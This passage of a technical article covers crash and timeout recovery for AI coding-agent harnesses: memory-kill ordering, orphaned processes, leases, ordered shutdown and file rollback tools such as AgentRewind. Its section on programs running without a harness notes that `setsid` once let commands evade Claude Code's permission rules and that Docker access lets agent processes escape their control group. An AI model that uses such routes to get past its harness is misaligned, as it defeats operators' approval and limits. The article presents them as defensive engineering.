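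Its main advice is to set the guaranteed memory and the kill threshold separately. If the two are equal, a one-second spike in memory use can end a run that would have succeeded. The gap should be wide enough to absorb such spikes but narrow enough that benchmark scores at the two levels don't clearly differ. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill threshold of three times the guarantee met these criteria.

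The advice also applies to working agents, but killing one can be more serious because it may already have changed something outside the sandbox. A benchmark can discard a dead container, so killing a run that was failing anyway loses little.

Terminal-Bench adopted the method for version 4.0, later in 2026. Its maintainers ran the tasks with ample time, processors and memory, and then chose settings for each that didn't affect the results. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's account, ran the calibration. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0, and most of the remaining errors are refusals or replies that exceed the model's length limit. The maintainers also removed eight tasks and fixed 19, so the calibration may not explain all of the improvement. They treat any change to an agent's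 resources as a new major version, which means rerunning the models.

Generous memory settings reduce the number of sandboxes a host can run, though. Li and colleagues used 50 tasks from version 4.0, with between 4 and 16 GB for each sandbox. A 128 GB host that reserves those amounts in full can run 32 of the smallest sandboxes or 8 of the largest.

### Which process should die first

In the library upgrade, the test run should be killed first, because it is the most likely source of a memory burst and takes only a few minutes to repeat. The package manager should be killed after that, because killing it can leave a lock file half written. A command that contacts the announcement service should come later still, because its outcome is the hardest to check. The harness should be killed last, because it has to record which command was killed and what is now uncertain.

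The kernel can't work out this order from memory use, so the harness has to supply it. It can raise the score of test commands, or give each command its own group with a hard limit. When a group reaches its own limit, the kernel kills only processes inside that group, so a runaway test run can't cause the kernel to kill the server. Ending a command's whole group also stops the helper programs it started. The message to the model should depend on the command. "Try a smaller test run" is good advice after a test, but after a command that may have sent something, the message should warn that the outcome is unknown.

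The harness needs its own group, outside the sandbox's, so that the sandbox's memory limit doesn't apply to it. It can still be affected if the whole host runs short of memory, which overcommitment makes possible. Setting `memory.min` on the harness's group reserves memory that the kernel won't take back, as long as the groups above it reserve enough as well. This keeps the harness from slowing down but doesn't affect which process the kernel kills, so the harness also needs a low `oom_score_adj`. Child processes inherit that value, so a harness that exempts itself has to reset it for every command it starts, or a runaway test run will be exempt too.

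Reserving 185 MB for each of 64 harnesses takes about 12 GB, less than a tenth of a 128 GB host. Reserving much more would be a mistake. Heo warns that protecting more memory than is generally available can lead to constant out-of-memory kills.

The monitor needs the same protection. The soft limit relies on it to detect a command that is short of memory and either give the command more or end it. If the monitor shares the command's limit, it slows down just when it has to act. Li and colleagues avoided this by placing all their sandboxes in one group with a combined limit of 112 GiB on the 128 GB machine. The program that controlled the sandboxes ran outside the group, with memory that the agents couldn't use up.

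## Programs left running after a timeout or crash

The kernel enforces memory limits, but the harness has to enforce time limits, and several coding agents have done so in ways that left programs running.

### How the test server outlives its shell

Suppose that during the library upgrade, the model requests one shell command that starts the test server in the background and then runs the tests. The harness starts a shell as process 4100 with a two-minute limit. The shell starts the server as process 4101 and the tests as process 4102. The tests hang, and after two minutes the harness kills process 4100.

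When a process ends, Linux doesn't end its children. The server and the test run keep running as orphaned processes, and the kernel assigns them a new parent, usually process 1 of the container. The server also keeps its port, so a second server can't start there. If the agent's next command runs the tests despite that error, they connect to the old server, which may still have the old library in memory. The model then treats the results as evidence about the new library.

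Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, had this fault in 2025. King reproduced it in *Kill shell tool process groups on timeout* with `next dev`, a web development server that starts child processes. When the time limit expired, Codex ended only the program it had started directly, and the agent stayed stuck. King's fix puts each shell command in its own process group, a set of processes that share a number and can receive a signal together. In the example, the shell, server and test run would all be in group 4100, and one kill signal would reach all three. In November 2025, another contributor, Electroid, reported the same fault in a second command runner inside Codex, which King's change had not fixed.

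A program can leave its group, however, by calling `setsid`, as background services normally do. This gives it a new group in a new session, which is a set of groups that usually covers everything started from one terminal. If the test server does this, it moves to group 4101, and a signal to group 4100 won't reach it. Searching for the shell's descendants will also miss the server once the shell is dead, because the server's parent is now process 1. `nohup` doesn't protect the server from a group kill, because it only makes a program ignore the signal for a closed terminal.

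A harness that kills a process group by a stored number can also kill the wrong programs. Electroid's proposed fix stored the shell's process number and killed the group with that number when the session closed. An automated reviewer pointed out that the kernel frees a number as soon as the harness collects the dead process's exit status, but the harness erased its stored copy slightly later. In between, the kernel could give the number to an unrelated program, and the harness would kill that program and its group.

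On macOS, new process groups also caused hangs. *Avoid setpgid for inherited stdio on macOS*, a Codex change from January 2026, addresses hangs in commands as simple as `elixir -v`, which prints a version number. Codex had moved these commands to a new group while they were still attached to its terminal, and only one group at a time can use a terminal for input. Leaving such a command in the harness's own group avoids the hang, but then the harness can't signal the group without also signalling itself.

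### A finished command that never returns

A leftover program can stall the agent even when the shell exits normally. The harness usually reads a command's output through a pipe, and background programs inherit the pipe's writing end from the shell. The kernel reports the end of the output only after every process holding the writing end has closed it.

dnouri (2025) traced a hang in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, to this cause after it ran `node server.js &`. The shell started the server and exited at once, but the server still held the pipe open, so OpenCode waited for as long as the server ran. dnouri's fix prevents the hang by detecting background commands and discarding their output, which loses the server's error messages. It could also miss a command that has no ampersand but runs a script that starts a server.

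Codex later changed how long it waits instead. The test in *Avoid hang when tool's process spawns grandchild that shares stderr/stdout* requires a timed-out command to return within nine seconds even if a grandchild is still alive. The fix returns control to the agent but leaves the grandchild running, so something else has to kill it, as the test itself does.

OpenCode had an unusual version of the fault in May 2026, in which its own server process kept a copy of the pipe's writing end. One command still showed as running 17 minutes after it started, although the shell and all its descendants had exited. Killing the command's processes could not have helped, because the harness was waiting for a pipe that its own server was holding open.

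### Moving slow commands to the background

Since version 2.0.19, in October 2025, Claude Code has moved long-running shell commands to the background instead of killing them at the time limit, according to the release notes that Claude Fast reproduces. On November 4, 2026, Anthropic extended a version of this with a three-minute limit to background subagents (agents started by another agent) on every model provider. A day earlier, it had also begun moving a busy background agent's running command to the background when a message arrives, so that the agent can read the message sooner.

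This saves work, since a ten-minute build is no longer killed after two minutes. But the harness now has to track every program it leaves running, and Anthropic's *Changelog* for March 2026 lists two related fixes. Version 2.1.73 fixed a bug that let background processes keep running after the subagent that started them had exited. Version 2.1.77 began killing background tasks whose output exceeded 5 GB, because a runaway program could fill the disk.

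Codex leaked programs through its subagents too. *The Subagent Resource Leak Problem* (2026) reports that helper processes for MCP, a protocol that connects models to tools, accumulated in proportion to the number of subagents one Codex process started. It recommends restarting Codex between large batches of work and using a new Codex process for each automated job. Its watchdog script warns when more than 50 helpers are running. An optional line in the script kills them, but it selects processes by name, so it would also kill helpers that another healthy session was using.

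### Work that never started and work that may have

After a timeout, the harness has to decide whether to run the command again. Cloudflare's *Errors and recovery*, published in August 2026 for a preview of its sandbox software, describes error classes that help with this decision by separating work that never reached the container from work that may have begun.

| Error | What it means | What the harness should do |
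|---|---|---|
| `ContainerUnavailableError` | The container wasn't ready and the operation didn't run | Wait, then run the whole operation |
| `OperationInterruptedError` | The container or sandbox changed during the call, and the work may have started | Check the state before repeating anything |
| `RPCTransportError` | The connection failed during the call, and the work may have started | Assume it may have run, and check |
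| `ProcessWaitTimeoutError` | Only the wait ended | Keep watching the process, or kill it |
| `StaleProcessHandleError` | The process belonged to an earlier container | Restart from the saved job |

If the connection fails while the package manager is rewriting the lock file, the container is still there and the package manager may still be working. A harness that retries immediately could have two package managers writing to the same file. The same retry is safe after a `ContainerUnavailableError`.

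In Cloudflare's system, a time limit on waiting for a process never kills the process, so the harness has to call `process.kill()` to stop it. `ProcessWaitTimeoutError` is the easiest error to misread, because "timeout" suggests that the command has stopped.

`getProcess` returns `null` both when no container is running and when the current container doesn't recognize the process number. In either case, developers can't tell from the result whether the command finished. Cloudflare therefore advises them to store the command, its folder, its settings and a checkpoint, as well as the process number.

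### Ways to end every program

Linux offers several ways to end a command and its descendants, and each misses something.

| Method | What it ends | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Signal to a process group | Every process still in the group | Programs that have moved to another group |
| Parent-death signal | A process that asked for the signal, when its parent dies | That process's own children |
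| Supervising first process | Orphans that it has adopted, if its code kills them | Everything, if the supervisor hangs |
| Process namespace | Every process inside, when the namespace's first process ends | Everything, if that first process stays alive |
| Control-group kill | Every process in the group and its subgroups | Programs that an outside service started for the agent |

The parent-death signal handles the case where the harness crashes and can't send signals itself. A new process asks the kernel to signal it when its parent dies. The parent may die before the request takes effect, so Codex's code also checks whether the new process's parent is already process 1. The process's own children don't inherit the request, so if the harness in the example crashed, the shell would die but the test server would survive.

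A supervisor running as process 1 can catch that server, because orphaned processes in a container normally become children of process 1. A dead process keeps its process number until its parent collects its exit status, so the supervisor must also do this for the orphans. In *Bug Report*, a user of the ChatGPT app for macOS described dead Codex processes accumulating under the app until the computer couldn't start new processes. Killing a dead process has no effect, so the user had to kill and relaunch the app. The user suggested adding a supervisor to collect dead processes and limiting the number of workers.

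A process namespace gives a command its own set of process numbers, starting from 1. When the namespace's process 1 ends, the kernel kills everything else in the namespace, including programs that called `setsid`. Anthropic added process namespaces to Claude Code on Linux in April 2026 as part of an optional setting. If the namespace's first process uses the parent-death signal to request an unconditional kill when the harness dies, a harness crash also ends every other process in the namespace.

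A surviving harness can end a command most thoroughly by killing the command's control group. If the harness instead lists processes and kills them one at a time, it can miss a program that the test run starts after the list is made. The `cgroup.kill` file in Linux control groups avoids this. According to Heo's kernel reference, writing "1" to the file kills every process in the group and its subgroups, and the kernel also handles processes that are being started or moved at that moment. A program can't escape by calling `setsid`, because a new session doesn't change its control group.

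A program can escape the agent's control group if something outside the group starts it. For example, an agent with access to Docker, a common program for running containers, can use Docker's background service to start a new container. The container runs in a different control group, so killing the agent's group leaves it running. The harness should block that access or keep a separate list of such containers.

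### A slow agent and its replacement

The harness itself may be left running. shjeong92 reported in *fix(cli): handle SIGHUP to prevent orphaned processes on terminal close* that OpenCode kept running and using memory after its user closed the terminal. The proposed fix responds to the signal sent when the terminal closes and forces an exit if cleanup takes longer than three seconds.

On a server, a supervisor may replace a harness that is slow but still running, as can happen with the self-hosted workers in Managed Agents. Two agents then work on the same task.

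OpenClaw's *Codex process recovery* describes how OpenClaw, an agent system that can run Codex as a child process, checks for leftover Codex processes after a hard stop. Before it starts each new process, it looks for registered ones from the previous run. Operators may see a connection that refuses to start. Refusing is safer than running two copies, but the check can't find a process on another machine.

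Across machines, the usual tool is a lease, which is permission to act for a limited time. Cary Gray and David Cheriton introduced leases in 1989 to keep cached copies of files consistent. The holder has to renew the lease before it expires, so a holder that crashes loses it automatically. But a paused holder may resume after its lease has expired and continue to act on it. Giving each new lease a higher number solves that problem. In a 2006 paper on Chubby, Google's lock service, Mike Burrows described such a number as part of a token that clients send with their requests, so that a server can reject requests with an outdated token.

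Suppose the maintainer's own release service checks these numbers and leases last 60 seconds.

| Time | Event | Highest number the service has seen |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | Agent A gets lease 7 and contacts the service | 7 |
| 12:00:50 | A confirms that its lease is valid, then its machine freezes | 7 |
| 12:01:00 | A's lease expires | 7 |
| 12:01:05 | Agent B gets lease 8 and contacts the service | 8 |
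| 12:01:20 | A's machine resumes and A sends the announcement with lease 7 | 8 |

The service rejects A's announcement because 7 is lower than 8. A ran its own check before the machine froze, so that check could not have prevented the duplicate. The service has to check the number when the request arrives.

B should also present its lease number to every service it may change before it does anything else. If B had spent its first minute reading files, the highest number the service had received would still have been 7 at 12:01:20, and the service would have accepted A's announcement. After presenting its number, B has to find out what A had already done, since the lease number doesn't undo earlier requests.

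Most outside services don't check lease numbers. An operator can put the check in a proxy that holds the agent's credentials, like the one in Managed Agents, and have it refuse requests from any harness with an old number. The proxy can't recall a request it has already forwarded. Chubby has a cruder option for servers that can't check such numbers: it can keep a failed holder's lock unavailable for up to a minute so that delayed requests have time to arrive.

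Giving each agent a number so that writes from the old one can be rejected doesn't work for files in a shared sandbox either, because nothing checks the number when a program writes to a file. If both agents can write to the same folder, the only reliable way to keep the old agent's programs from interfering with the replacement's work is to kill them or give the replacement its own copy of the folder.

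### Running without a harness

An orphaned process is still subject to restrictions that the kernel or the network enforces, such as blocked folders and addresses, but not to those that the harness enforces. The harness no longer stops it at a time limit, records its output in the session log or requires approval for its next action. If the maintainer withdraws the agent's permission to send announcements, a script already running may still have the key to send one.

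Removing credentials from the environment of commands reduces the harm that leftover programs can do. In March 2026, Anthropic added an optional setting to Claude Code that removes Anthropic's and cloud providers' credentials from the environment of shell commands and other child processes. It doesn't remove keys stored in files. A month later, Anthropic changed Claude Code's permission rules so that a rule forbidding a command also matches when the command follows `setsid`, which detaches a program from its process group. Previously, adding `setsid` could have hidden the command from the rule.

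*Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes* describes test runs that an agent started under Windows Subsystem for Linux and that lasted 19 to 25 hours. Cursor's sandbox wrapper could hang during startup, and the agent's retries left the old processes running. The suggested workaround was an older terminal tool that leaves no orphaned processes but runs commands without the sandbox. This is a bad choice for anyone whose agent handles untrusted material, because an unsandboxed command can read or change anything the user can, while leftover test runs mostly waste processor time.

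### Shutting down in order

The best way to stop a sandbox that may still be active is to first block it from affecting anything outside, then end its programs.

1. Cut off the network and credentials from outside the sandbox. A program that receives a polite request to stop may send a last message or upload its remaining data, and this step prevents that. The harness should note which requests were under way, because their outcomes are now unknown.
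2. Freeze the control group. Writing "1" to `cgroup.freeze` stops the processes without ending them, and `cgroup.events` shows when they have all stopped. The harness can then record what was running and, if it needs evidence, copy files that are no longer changing.
3. Kill the group with `cgroup.kill`. Heo's reference confirms that a kill signal works on frozen processes.
4. Wait until `cgroup.events` contains `populated 0`, which means that no live process remains in the group or its subgroups. Only then should a replacement use the same files or port.

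Step 4 is easy to skip. *wait for process group* (2019), which explains how the build tool Bazel ends its tests, warns that the kill call only sends a signal. The call can return while processes are still alive. A process waiting on a faulty disk may take a long time to die. If the process group never empties, the harness should abandon the sandbox and build another.

This order gives programs no chance to save their work. After an ordinary timeout, the harness can send a database a stop signal and wait a few seconds before killing it. It shouldn't give that time to an agent it has already replaced, because the old agent could keep acting. A database with write-ahead logging should recover even from a forced kill.

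### Resources left running in the cloud

Killing every process in a sandbox doesn't affect machines the agent has rented elsewhere. Suppose the agent tests the upgrade on a cloud server that costs $3 an hour, and its sandbox crashes at 6 p.m. on Friday. By 8 a.m. on Monday the server has cost $186. It may also have an open port and a copy of the project's keys.

Scheduled jobs can also keep running after a sandbox stops. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, a timer set with the `/loop` command stops with its container. Since November 6, 2026, Anthropic has warned users of this and offered a loop that continues after the container stops. This loop is useful for a nightly check, but whoever shuts down the session has to cancel the loop separately.

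The harness should record each such resource before creating it, label it with the session's name, and give it an expiry date if the provider allows one. A cleanup program can then compare the provider's list of resources with the sessions still active. Cloudflare documents how to list a user's sandboxes and record when and why each one stopped. The cleanup program needs its own credentials, because step 1 of the shutdown has already cut off the agent's. It should delete only resources with a matching label, because an unlabeled database may belong to a colleague rather than the agent.

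## Half-finished file changes: a transactional sandbox and AgentRewind

Once every program in a sandbox has stopped, some of its files may be left half changed, and the new harness has to decide what to keep.

The damage depends on whether only the program stopped or the whole machine did. When a program writes to a file, Linux copies the data into the kernel's memory and sends it to the disk later, as Jones explains in *Durability*. If the kernel kills only the package manager, the data already written still reaches the disk, and the file ends where the writing stopped. If the whole machine loses power, the data in memory is lost too, and the disk may hold later changes without the earlier ones.

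### Three sizes of partial write

The smallest partial write affects one file. Many programs update a file by emptying it and writing the new content, so a crash in between destroys the old version before the new one exists. The file system can't reliably prevent this by postponing the emptying because, as a developer explained in a bug discussion on Launchpad, a program could wait two hours before writing to the file. The damage is usually easy to detect; for example, a lock file that breaks off partway won't parse.

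A larger change, such as the library upgrade, involves several files, including the project's list of dependencies, the lock file and the installed packages. If the package manager stops between two of these updates, every file may be complete, but the lock file may list a version that isn't installed. Checking each file separately won't reveal this.

A tool may also leave behind its own record of unfinished work. Git, for example, creates a file called `index.lock` while it updates its list of staged changes, to stop other Git commands from changing the list at the same time. (This file is unrelated to the package manager's lock file.) If Git is killed before it removes `index.lock`, later commands that need to update the list fail. The right fix is to delete the file, but only after checking that no Git process is still running.

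Database migrations, which are scripts that change a database's structure, cause a similar problem. Suppose a migration adds a column, fills it and then deletes an old one. If the migration tool saves each step separately and crashes after the first, running the script again fails because the column already exists. Skipping the script leaves the column empty. Some databases can run the whole migration as one transaction, which avoids the problem.

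### Replacing one file safely

The standard way to update one file is to leave the old version alone until the new one is complete. Borrill (2026) lists four steps for this in *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake*.

| Step | What it protects against |
|---|---|
| Write the new content to a temporary file | A crash during writing, which now damages only the temporary file |
| Flush the temporary file to disk with `fsync` | A power cut that preserves the new name but not the content |
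| Rename the temporary file over the original | A reader or a crash catching the file half replaced |
| Flush the folder with `fsync` | A power cut that undoes the rename |

The first and third steps are enough if the program fails but the machine keeps running. The two flushes matter when the machine itself fails. The temporary file should be on the same file system as the original, because a move between file systems is a copy followed by a deletion, which a crash can interrupt. In a container, `/tmp` may well be on a different file system from the project.

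Programs often skip the first flush. In 2022 a kernel developer described how a text editor could rename a new configuration file into place without flushing it, so that a power cut would leave the file empty. Theodore Ts'o (2022), who maintains the Linux file system ext4, replied on the kernel mailing list that such programs are buggy. ext4 tries to protect them, but Ts'o called this protection a best effort and estimated that, with one common setting, data could stay at risk for up to five seconds, plus the time the write takes.

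Even the careful sequence depends on the file system. *SquirrelFS* (2024) notes that under an older design called soft updates, a crash during a rename can leave both names in place. A flush can also fail. Rebello, Patel and colleagues, in *Can Applications Recover from fsync Failures?*, found that all three Linux file systems they tested mark the data as clean after a failed flush, so a second flush may report success without writing anything. A harness that gets an error from `fsync` should write the content again to a new file.

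Experienced developers often get this wrong. Pillai, Chidambaram and colleagues (2014), in *All File Systems Are Not Created Equal*, built a tool that records an application's file operations, works out what the disk could contain after a crash, and checks whether the application can recover. They found 60 weaknesses in 11 widely used applications, including Git and PostgreSQL. Seven of the 11 had trouble recovering if writes reached the disk out of order. In Git, if a rename reached the disk before the data it depended on, all further commits could fail.

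Developers may have fixed many of those bugs since, but an agent writing a script mid-task is unlikely to be more careful than Git's developers were. The researchers recommend using a library such as SQLite instead of inventing a new sequence, which is also good advice for a harness that stores its own checkpoints.

### One command in a transactional sandbox

Safe replacement protects one file at a time, and a harness can't rewrite every package manager to use it. It can save the whole folder before a command and restore it if the command fails. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, proposed this in December 2025, borrowing the idea of a transaction from databases. If the library in the example is a Python package, the upgrade goes through five stages:

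1. **Interception.** A policy program reads the command. It lets read-only commands such as `git status` run immediately and blocks destructive ones such as `rm -rf /`. `pip install` changes files, so it needs a snapshot.
2. **Snapshot.** The sandbox copies the project folder.
3. **Execution.** The command runs on the original folder.
4. **Check.** The sandbox reads the exit code, a number that a program returns when it ends. Zero normally means success.
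5. **Commit or rollback.** If the code is zero, the sandbox deletes the snapshot. Otherwise it restores the folder and tells the agent that it has rolled back the change.

Yan tested a prototype on a 250 MB Python project with ten scenarios, half of them valid and half involving syntax errors, destructive commands or conflicting packages. The agent used a model with only about 26 million parameters. All 80 attempts, 20 in each of four categories, went as intended, including 20 rollbacks after failed commands. Even if the attempts were independent, 20 successes out of 20 would be consistent with a true failure rate of almost 14%. They were not independent, because they repeated the same ten scenarios.

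A `pip install` took 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it. Yan describes the extra 1.82 seconds as a 14.5% overhead, but it is 39% of the time without the sandbox. Neither percentage applies well to other commands, because most of the delay comes from copying the folder. At the same speed, a 5 GB project would add about 36 seconds to every command that needs a snapshot. The test machine used ZFS, a file system that can take snapshots without copying everything, but the prototype copied files so that it would work on other file systems too.

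The tests show that the sandbox can restore a folder when a command reports failure. Yan's conclusion that it "guarantees atomic execution" goes well beyond that. An exit code is a poor guide to whether a change was good. A test run that finds a bug returns a nonzero code, so the sandbox would discard any report the tests saved in the folder. A script that deletes the wrong files but finishes normally returns zero, and the sandbox then deletes the only good copy.

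The policy program is also easy to get around. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 52 of them, a filter had judged a command by its text and missed its effect. For instance, blocking `rm` doesn't stop a Python script from deleting the same file.

More importantly for crash recovery, Yan's published procedure has no step for a sandbox program that dies before it can read the exit code.

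### AgentRewind: going back to an earlier decision

Yan also noticed that small models sometimes kept retrying a command the sandbox had refused. A rollback can lead to the same wasted retries if the agent learns only that something failed. AgentRewind (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) restores the conversation along with the files and adds a note about what went wrong.

AgentRewind records every model call, including the messages sent and the reply, and every tool call, including the arguments and the result. Between calls, it also saves the project folder as a commit in a private Git repository outside the folder, so its snapshots don't mix with the project's own history. A checkpoint consists of the messages sent in one model call and the files as they were just before that call.

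AgentRewind gives the agent two extra tools. One lists up to 80 earlier checkpoints with a summary of what happened after each. The other goes back to a chosen checkpoint and requires the agent to write a note to its earlier self about what it tried and what to do differently. AgentRewind then compares the current files with the saved ones. It deletes files that didn't exist at the checkpoint, reverts changed files and restores files the agent deleted. It starts a new process, loads the old conversation from the log without repeating any calls, and inserts the notes from all previous attempts as one system message.

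Zhuang and colleagues tested this on MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks they adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each task has between 5 and 12 hidden requirements. When the agent submits its work, it learns only the first requirement it failed, and a run ends after five consecutive submissions that fail on the same requirement. They compared four strategies, running each three times with two models.

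| Strategy | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start again with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Have another model review each action first | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

In one task, for example, the agent had to repair a library for astronomical images and catalog a set of files without altering six deliberately broken ones. A wrong setting made the catalog program overwrite all six. An agent that carried on from there made new broken files, but they didn't match the originals. An agent that started over got the originals back but lost its repairs, and didn't succeed in 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before cataloging, which restored the six files and kept its repairs, and then changed the setting.

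MettleBench suits AgentRewind because many of the benchmark's tasks involve steps that ordinary tools can't undo. The gain was much smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where AgentRewind completed 83.1% of tasks, compared with 78.7% for continuing. With GPT-5.4 mini, AgentRewind's lead over starting again on MettleBench could be due to chance.

In tests with parts of AgentRewind switched off, GPT-5.4 completed 43.9% of the tasks when the conversation was restored but the files were not, compared with 62.2% with no rewinding. When both were restored but the notes were left out, it completed 51.2%. The first result is the most useful for crash recovery, because a harness that loads an old conversation after a crash and connects it to newer files creates the same mismatch. Restoring half the state may therefore be worse than restoring none.

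The experiment didn't test crashes. The agent chose when to rewind, after receiving a message that its submission had failed. Agents often get no such message in real work. In the reports collected by Zhong and colleagues where the agent's reaction was known, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. The MettleBench runs also had no time limit on shell commands, so the researchers killed four hung commands by hand and reran the tasks. Their statistical analysis excluded runs in which a signal had killed the program running the agent.

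### The half-written lock file

If the package manager fails while rewriting the lock file but the harness keeps running, Yan's sandbox gets a nonzero exit code and restores the old lock file. AgentRewind can also restore it, because it saved the folder before the command started.

In the original example the harness dies too, and neither system has a tested way to recover from that. Yan's copy may still be on disk, but something has to look for it at startup and treat it as a sign of an unfinished command. The copy also needs a mark showing that it is complete, like the commit mark of Lampson and Sturgis. AgentRewind comes closer to handling this case, since every rewind already starts a new process from files on disk. But a dead agent can't choose a checkpoint or write a note. The restarted harness would have to do both from the log, and the note should mention any request that may have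 left the sandbox, because rewinding removes that request from the conversation.

Restoring the lock file doesn't restore packages that `pip` installed outside the saved folder. The new versions stay installed, while the lock file again lists the old ones. The harness should reinstall the packages from the restored lock file before the agent runs any tests.

AgentRewind has another gap that affects ordinary coding projects. If the project folder is itself a Git repository, AgentRewind doesn't save or restore its top-level `.git` folder. A rewind therefore returns the files to an earlier version but leaves the agent's commits in the history. An abandoned `index.lock` would also remain, and the next Git command that needs that lock would fail. Only 2 of the 82 MettleBench tasks have this layout, so the benchmark barely tests it.

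### A database whose server is still running

Suppose the test server in the example keeps its data in a PostgreSQL database whose files are in the project folder. At the checkpoint, a table has 100 rows. The tests add 40 more, and then the harness restores the files while PostgreSQL is still running.

The files again contain 100 rows, but PostgreSQL keeps parts of its tables in memory and may still return 140. When it next writes one of those parts to disk, it puts newer data into an older file. An index may then point to rows that aren't there. PostgreSQL's *File System Level Backup* therefore requires users to shut down the server before restoring its files. They must also restore the whole database, because a table's file is unusable without the separate files that record which transactions finished.

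The saved copy may also be inconsistent, because both Yan's prototype and AgentRewind save a folder file by file, and a running database can change one file after they have saved another. A frozen snapshot of the whole volume avoids this by capturing every file at the same instant. PostgreSQL starts from such a snapshot as it would after a crash, by replaying its write-ahead log.

SQLite, which runs inside the program that uses it, has a similar weakness. During a transaction it keeps recovery information in a second file, the journal. *How To Corrupt An SQLite Database File* warns against replacing a database without deleting the old journal, since SQLite may later apply that journal to the new database and corrupt it. Replacing the file while a program has it open can also cause corruption. That program goes on using the old file, which no longer has a name, while new programs open the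 replacement. Both use the same journal name, so recovery for one can insert data from the other.

The safe order is to stop every program that uses the database, restore the database together with its journal or log, restart the server, and let it finish its own recovery before the agent continues. The harness can also save the data with the database's own export command instead of copying its files. For a small test database, rebuilding from scratch is probably simpler than either. Some newer systems avoid the mismatch by saving the state of running programs along with the files.

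### Erasing somebody else's edits

A file snapshot shows what changed but not who changed it. Suppose the agent works directly in the maintainer's project folder and saves a checkpoint at 2:00. The maintainer rewrites the installation guide at 2:10. At 2:20 the agent rewinds, and the guide goes back to its old text. If the maintainer had created a new file instead, the rewind would have deleted it.

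AgentRewind may have a copy of the lost edit in its private repository if it saved the folder after 2:10, but the maintainer has to know to look there. Yan's sandbox erases only edits made while a failing command is running, but it keeps no copy of them. The project's own Git history doesn't contain edits that the maintainer hasn't committed.

The best protection is to give the agent its own copy of the files. *KISS Sorcar* (2026), a coding assistant, creates a Git worktree for each task, a second working folder attached to the same repository. It copies the user's uncommitted edits into the worktree and commits them as a baseline, so the agent starts from what the user sees. When the task ends, it merges only the changes after that baseline. Rolling back the worktree can't change the maintainer's guide, and if both have changed the same lines, Git reports a conflict that a person can resolve.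 KISS Sorcar stores the details of each worktree in Git, so it can find unfinished work after a restart.

However, if the folder isn't a Git repository, or the repository has no commits yet, KISS Sorcar defaults to working directly on the user's files. This is a bad default because the user loses the protection when there is also no Git history to restore the files from. It would be better to fail closed (refuse to act when a safeguard is missing) and ask the user first.

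File systems can provide separate copies without Git. The file system in *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) gives each attempt its own view of the folder and stores only the files the attempt changes. The agent can merge a successful attempt in one step or discard a failed one. YoloFS, built by Zhong and colleagues, keeps all of an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents using YoloFS noticed and undid the damage in 8. The user could still reject the changes in the other 3.

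None of this isolates programs outside the folder. If the settings in both copies point to the same PostgreSQL server, a migration the agent runs in its worktree also changes the maintainer's database, and deleting the worktree won't undo the migration.

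## Saving files and running programs together: Crab and DeltaBox

In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a sandbox has to be restored after a failure. They took 50 Terminal-Bench tasks that an agent had already solved, caused one failure at a random point in each, and compared three ways of recovering. They first replayed the model's recorded actions, so the model could not adapt to the damage, and then repeated the test with a live model.

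| What recovery restored | Tasks solved, replay | Tasks solved, live model |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 6% | 28% |
| The conversation and the files | 48% | 34% |
| Nothing: the task started again | 100% | 100% |

Starting again always worked, but it raised the median time to a solution by 81% under replay and 55% with the live model.

The live model repaired some of the damage, which is presumably why recovery from the conversation alone rose from 3 tasks to 14. With the files restored as well, the live model solved only 17 tasks, compared with 24 under replay. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent that notices something missing may try to fix it and so move the sandbox further from its original state. The live model solved just three more tasks with the files than without them, a difference that could easily be chance.

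### Copying memory, files or a whole machine

Saving a running program is called process checkpointing, and on Linux the usual tool is CRIU. It freezes a group of processes and writes their memory to disk, along with details such as which files they have open, so it can rebuild them later. The more memory the processes use, the more CRIU writes. Wu and colleagues found that, on a machine with fast local disks, 16 simultaneous checkpoints of 128 MB took 1.3 seconds, and 64 checkpoints of 1 GB took 47 seconds.

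CRIU can save time by writing only the memory pages that the kernel has marked as changed since the last dump. But *Planarian* points out that after a restore, the kernel marks every page as changed, so the next dump is a full one. This slows down an agent that rolls back often. Planarian clears the marks just before the restored programs start running. It also has to adjust the checkpoint's recorded time, because CRIU otherwise won't build on a checkpoint older than the process.

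Files are much faster to save if the file system supports copy-on-write, because a snapshot then copies no file contents. The file system keeps the existing blocks and writes later changes to new ones. Snapshots with ZFS, the file system that Crab uses, took no more than 22 milliseconds in Wu and colleagues' tests.

A third option is to save the whole virtual machine, including its kernel. Firecracker, a program that runs small virtual machines, pauses the machine and saves its memory and the state of its virtual hardware. Users have to copy the disks themselves before the machine resumes, or the disks may no longer match the saved memory. Firecracker guarantees only that disk data has reached the host's file system, not the physical disk.

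### A hundred sandboxes on one host

Process checkpoints become a problem when many sandboxes share a host. In Wu and colleagues' recordings, the median turn took 3.34 seconds. With 100 sandboxes on a 128-core machine, checkpointing after every turn would produce a median of 17 checkpoint requests a second. If each checkpoint wrote 185 MB, roughly what Zheng and colleagues measured for a harness alone, the host would write about 3.1 GB a second.

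Most turns don't change anything worth saving, though, because the agent only reads or searches files. About 4 requests a second remain if 75% of turns need no checkpoint, and about 2 if 87% need none, as Wu and colleagues found for Claude Code. Some of those requests involve only files. Just 8% of Claude Code's turns needed a copy of memory, which works out at 1.4 memory dumps a second, or about 250 MB a second at the same size per dump.

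It is hard to know which turns to skip. Shell commands made up 60% of the tool calls in the recordings, and a command such as `python script.py` might edit files, start a server or only print a number. The text of a command is little help in predicting this, since only 1% of 12,483 shell commands contained the syntax for running something in the background.

### How Crab chooses what to save

Crab therefore watches what each turn does to the sandbox.

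1. **Finding the end of a turn.** The agent's requests to the model pass through a proxy. A new request means that the agent has finished the previous turn's tool calls.
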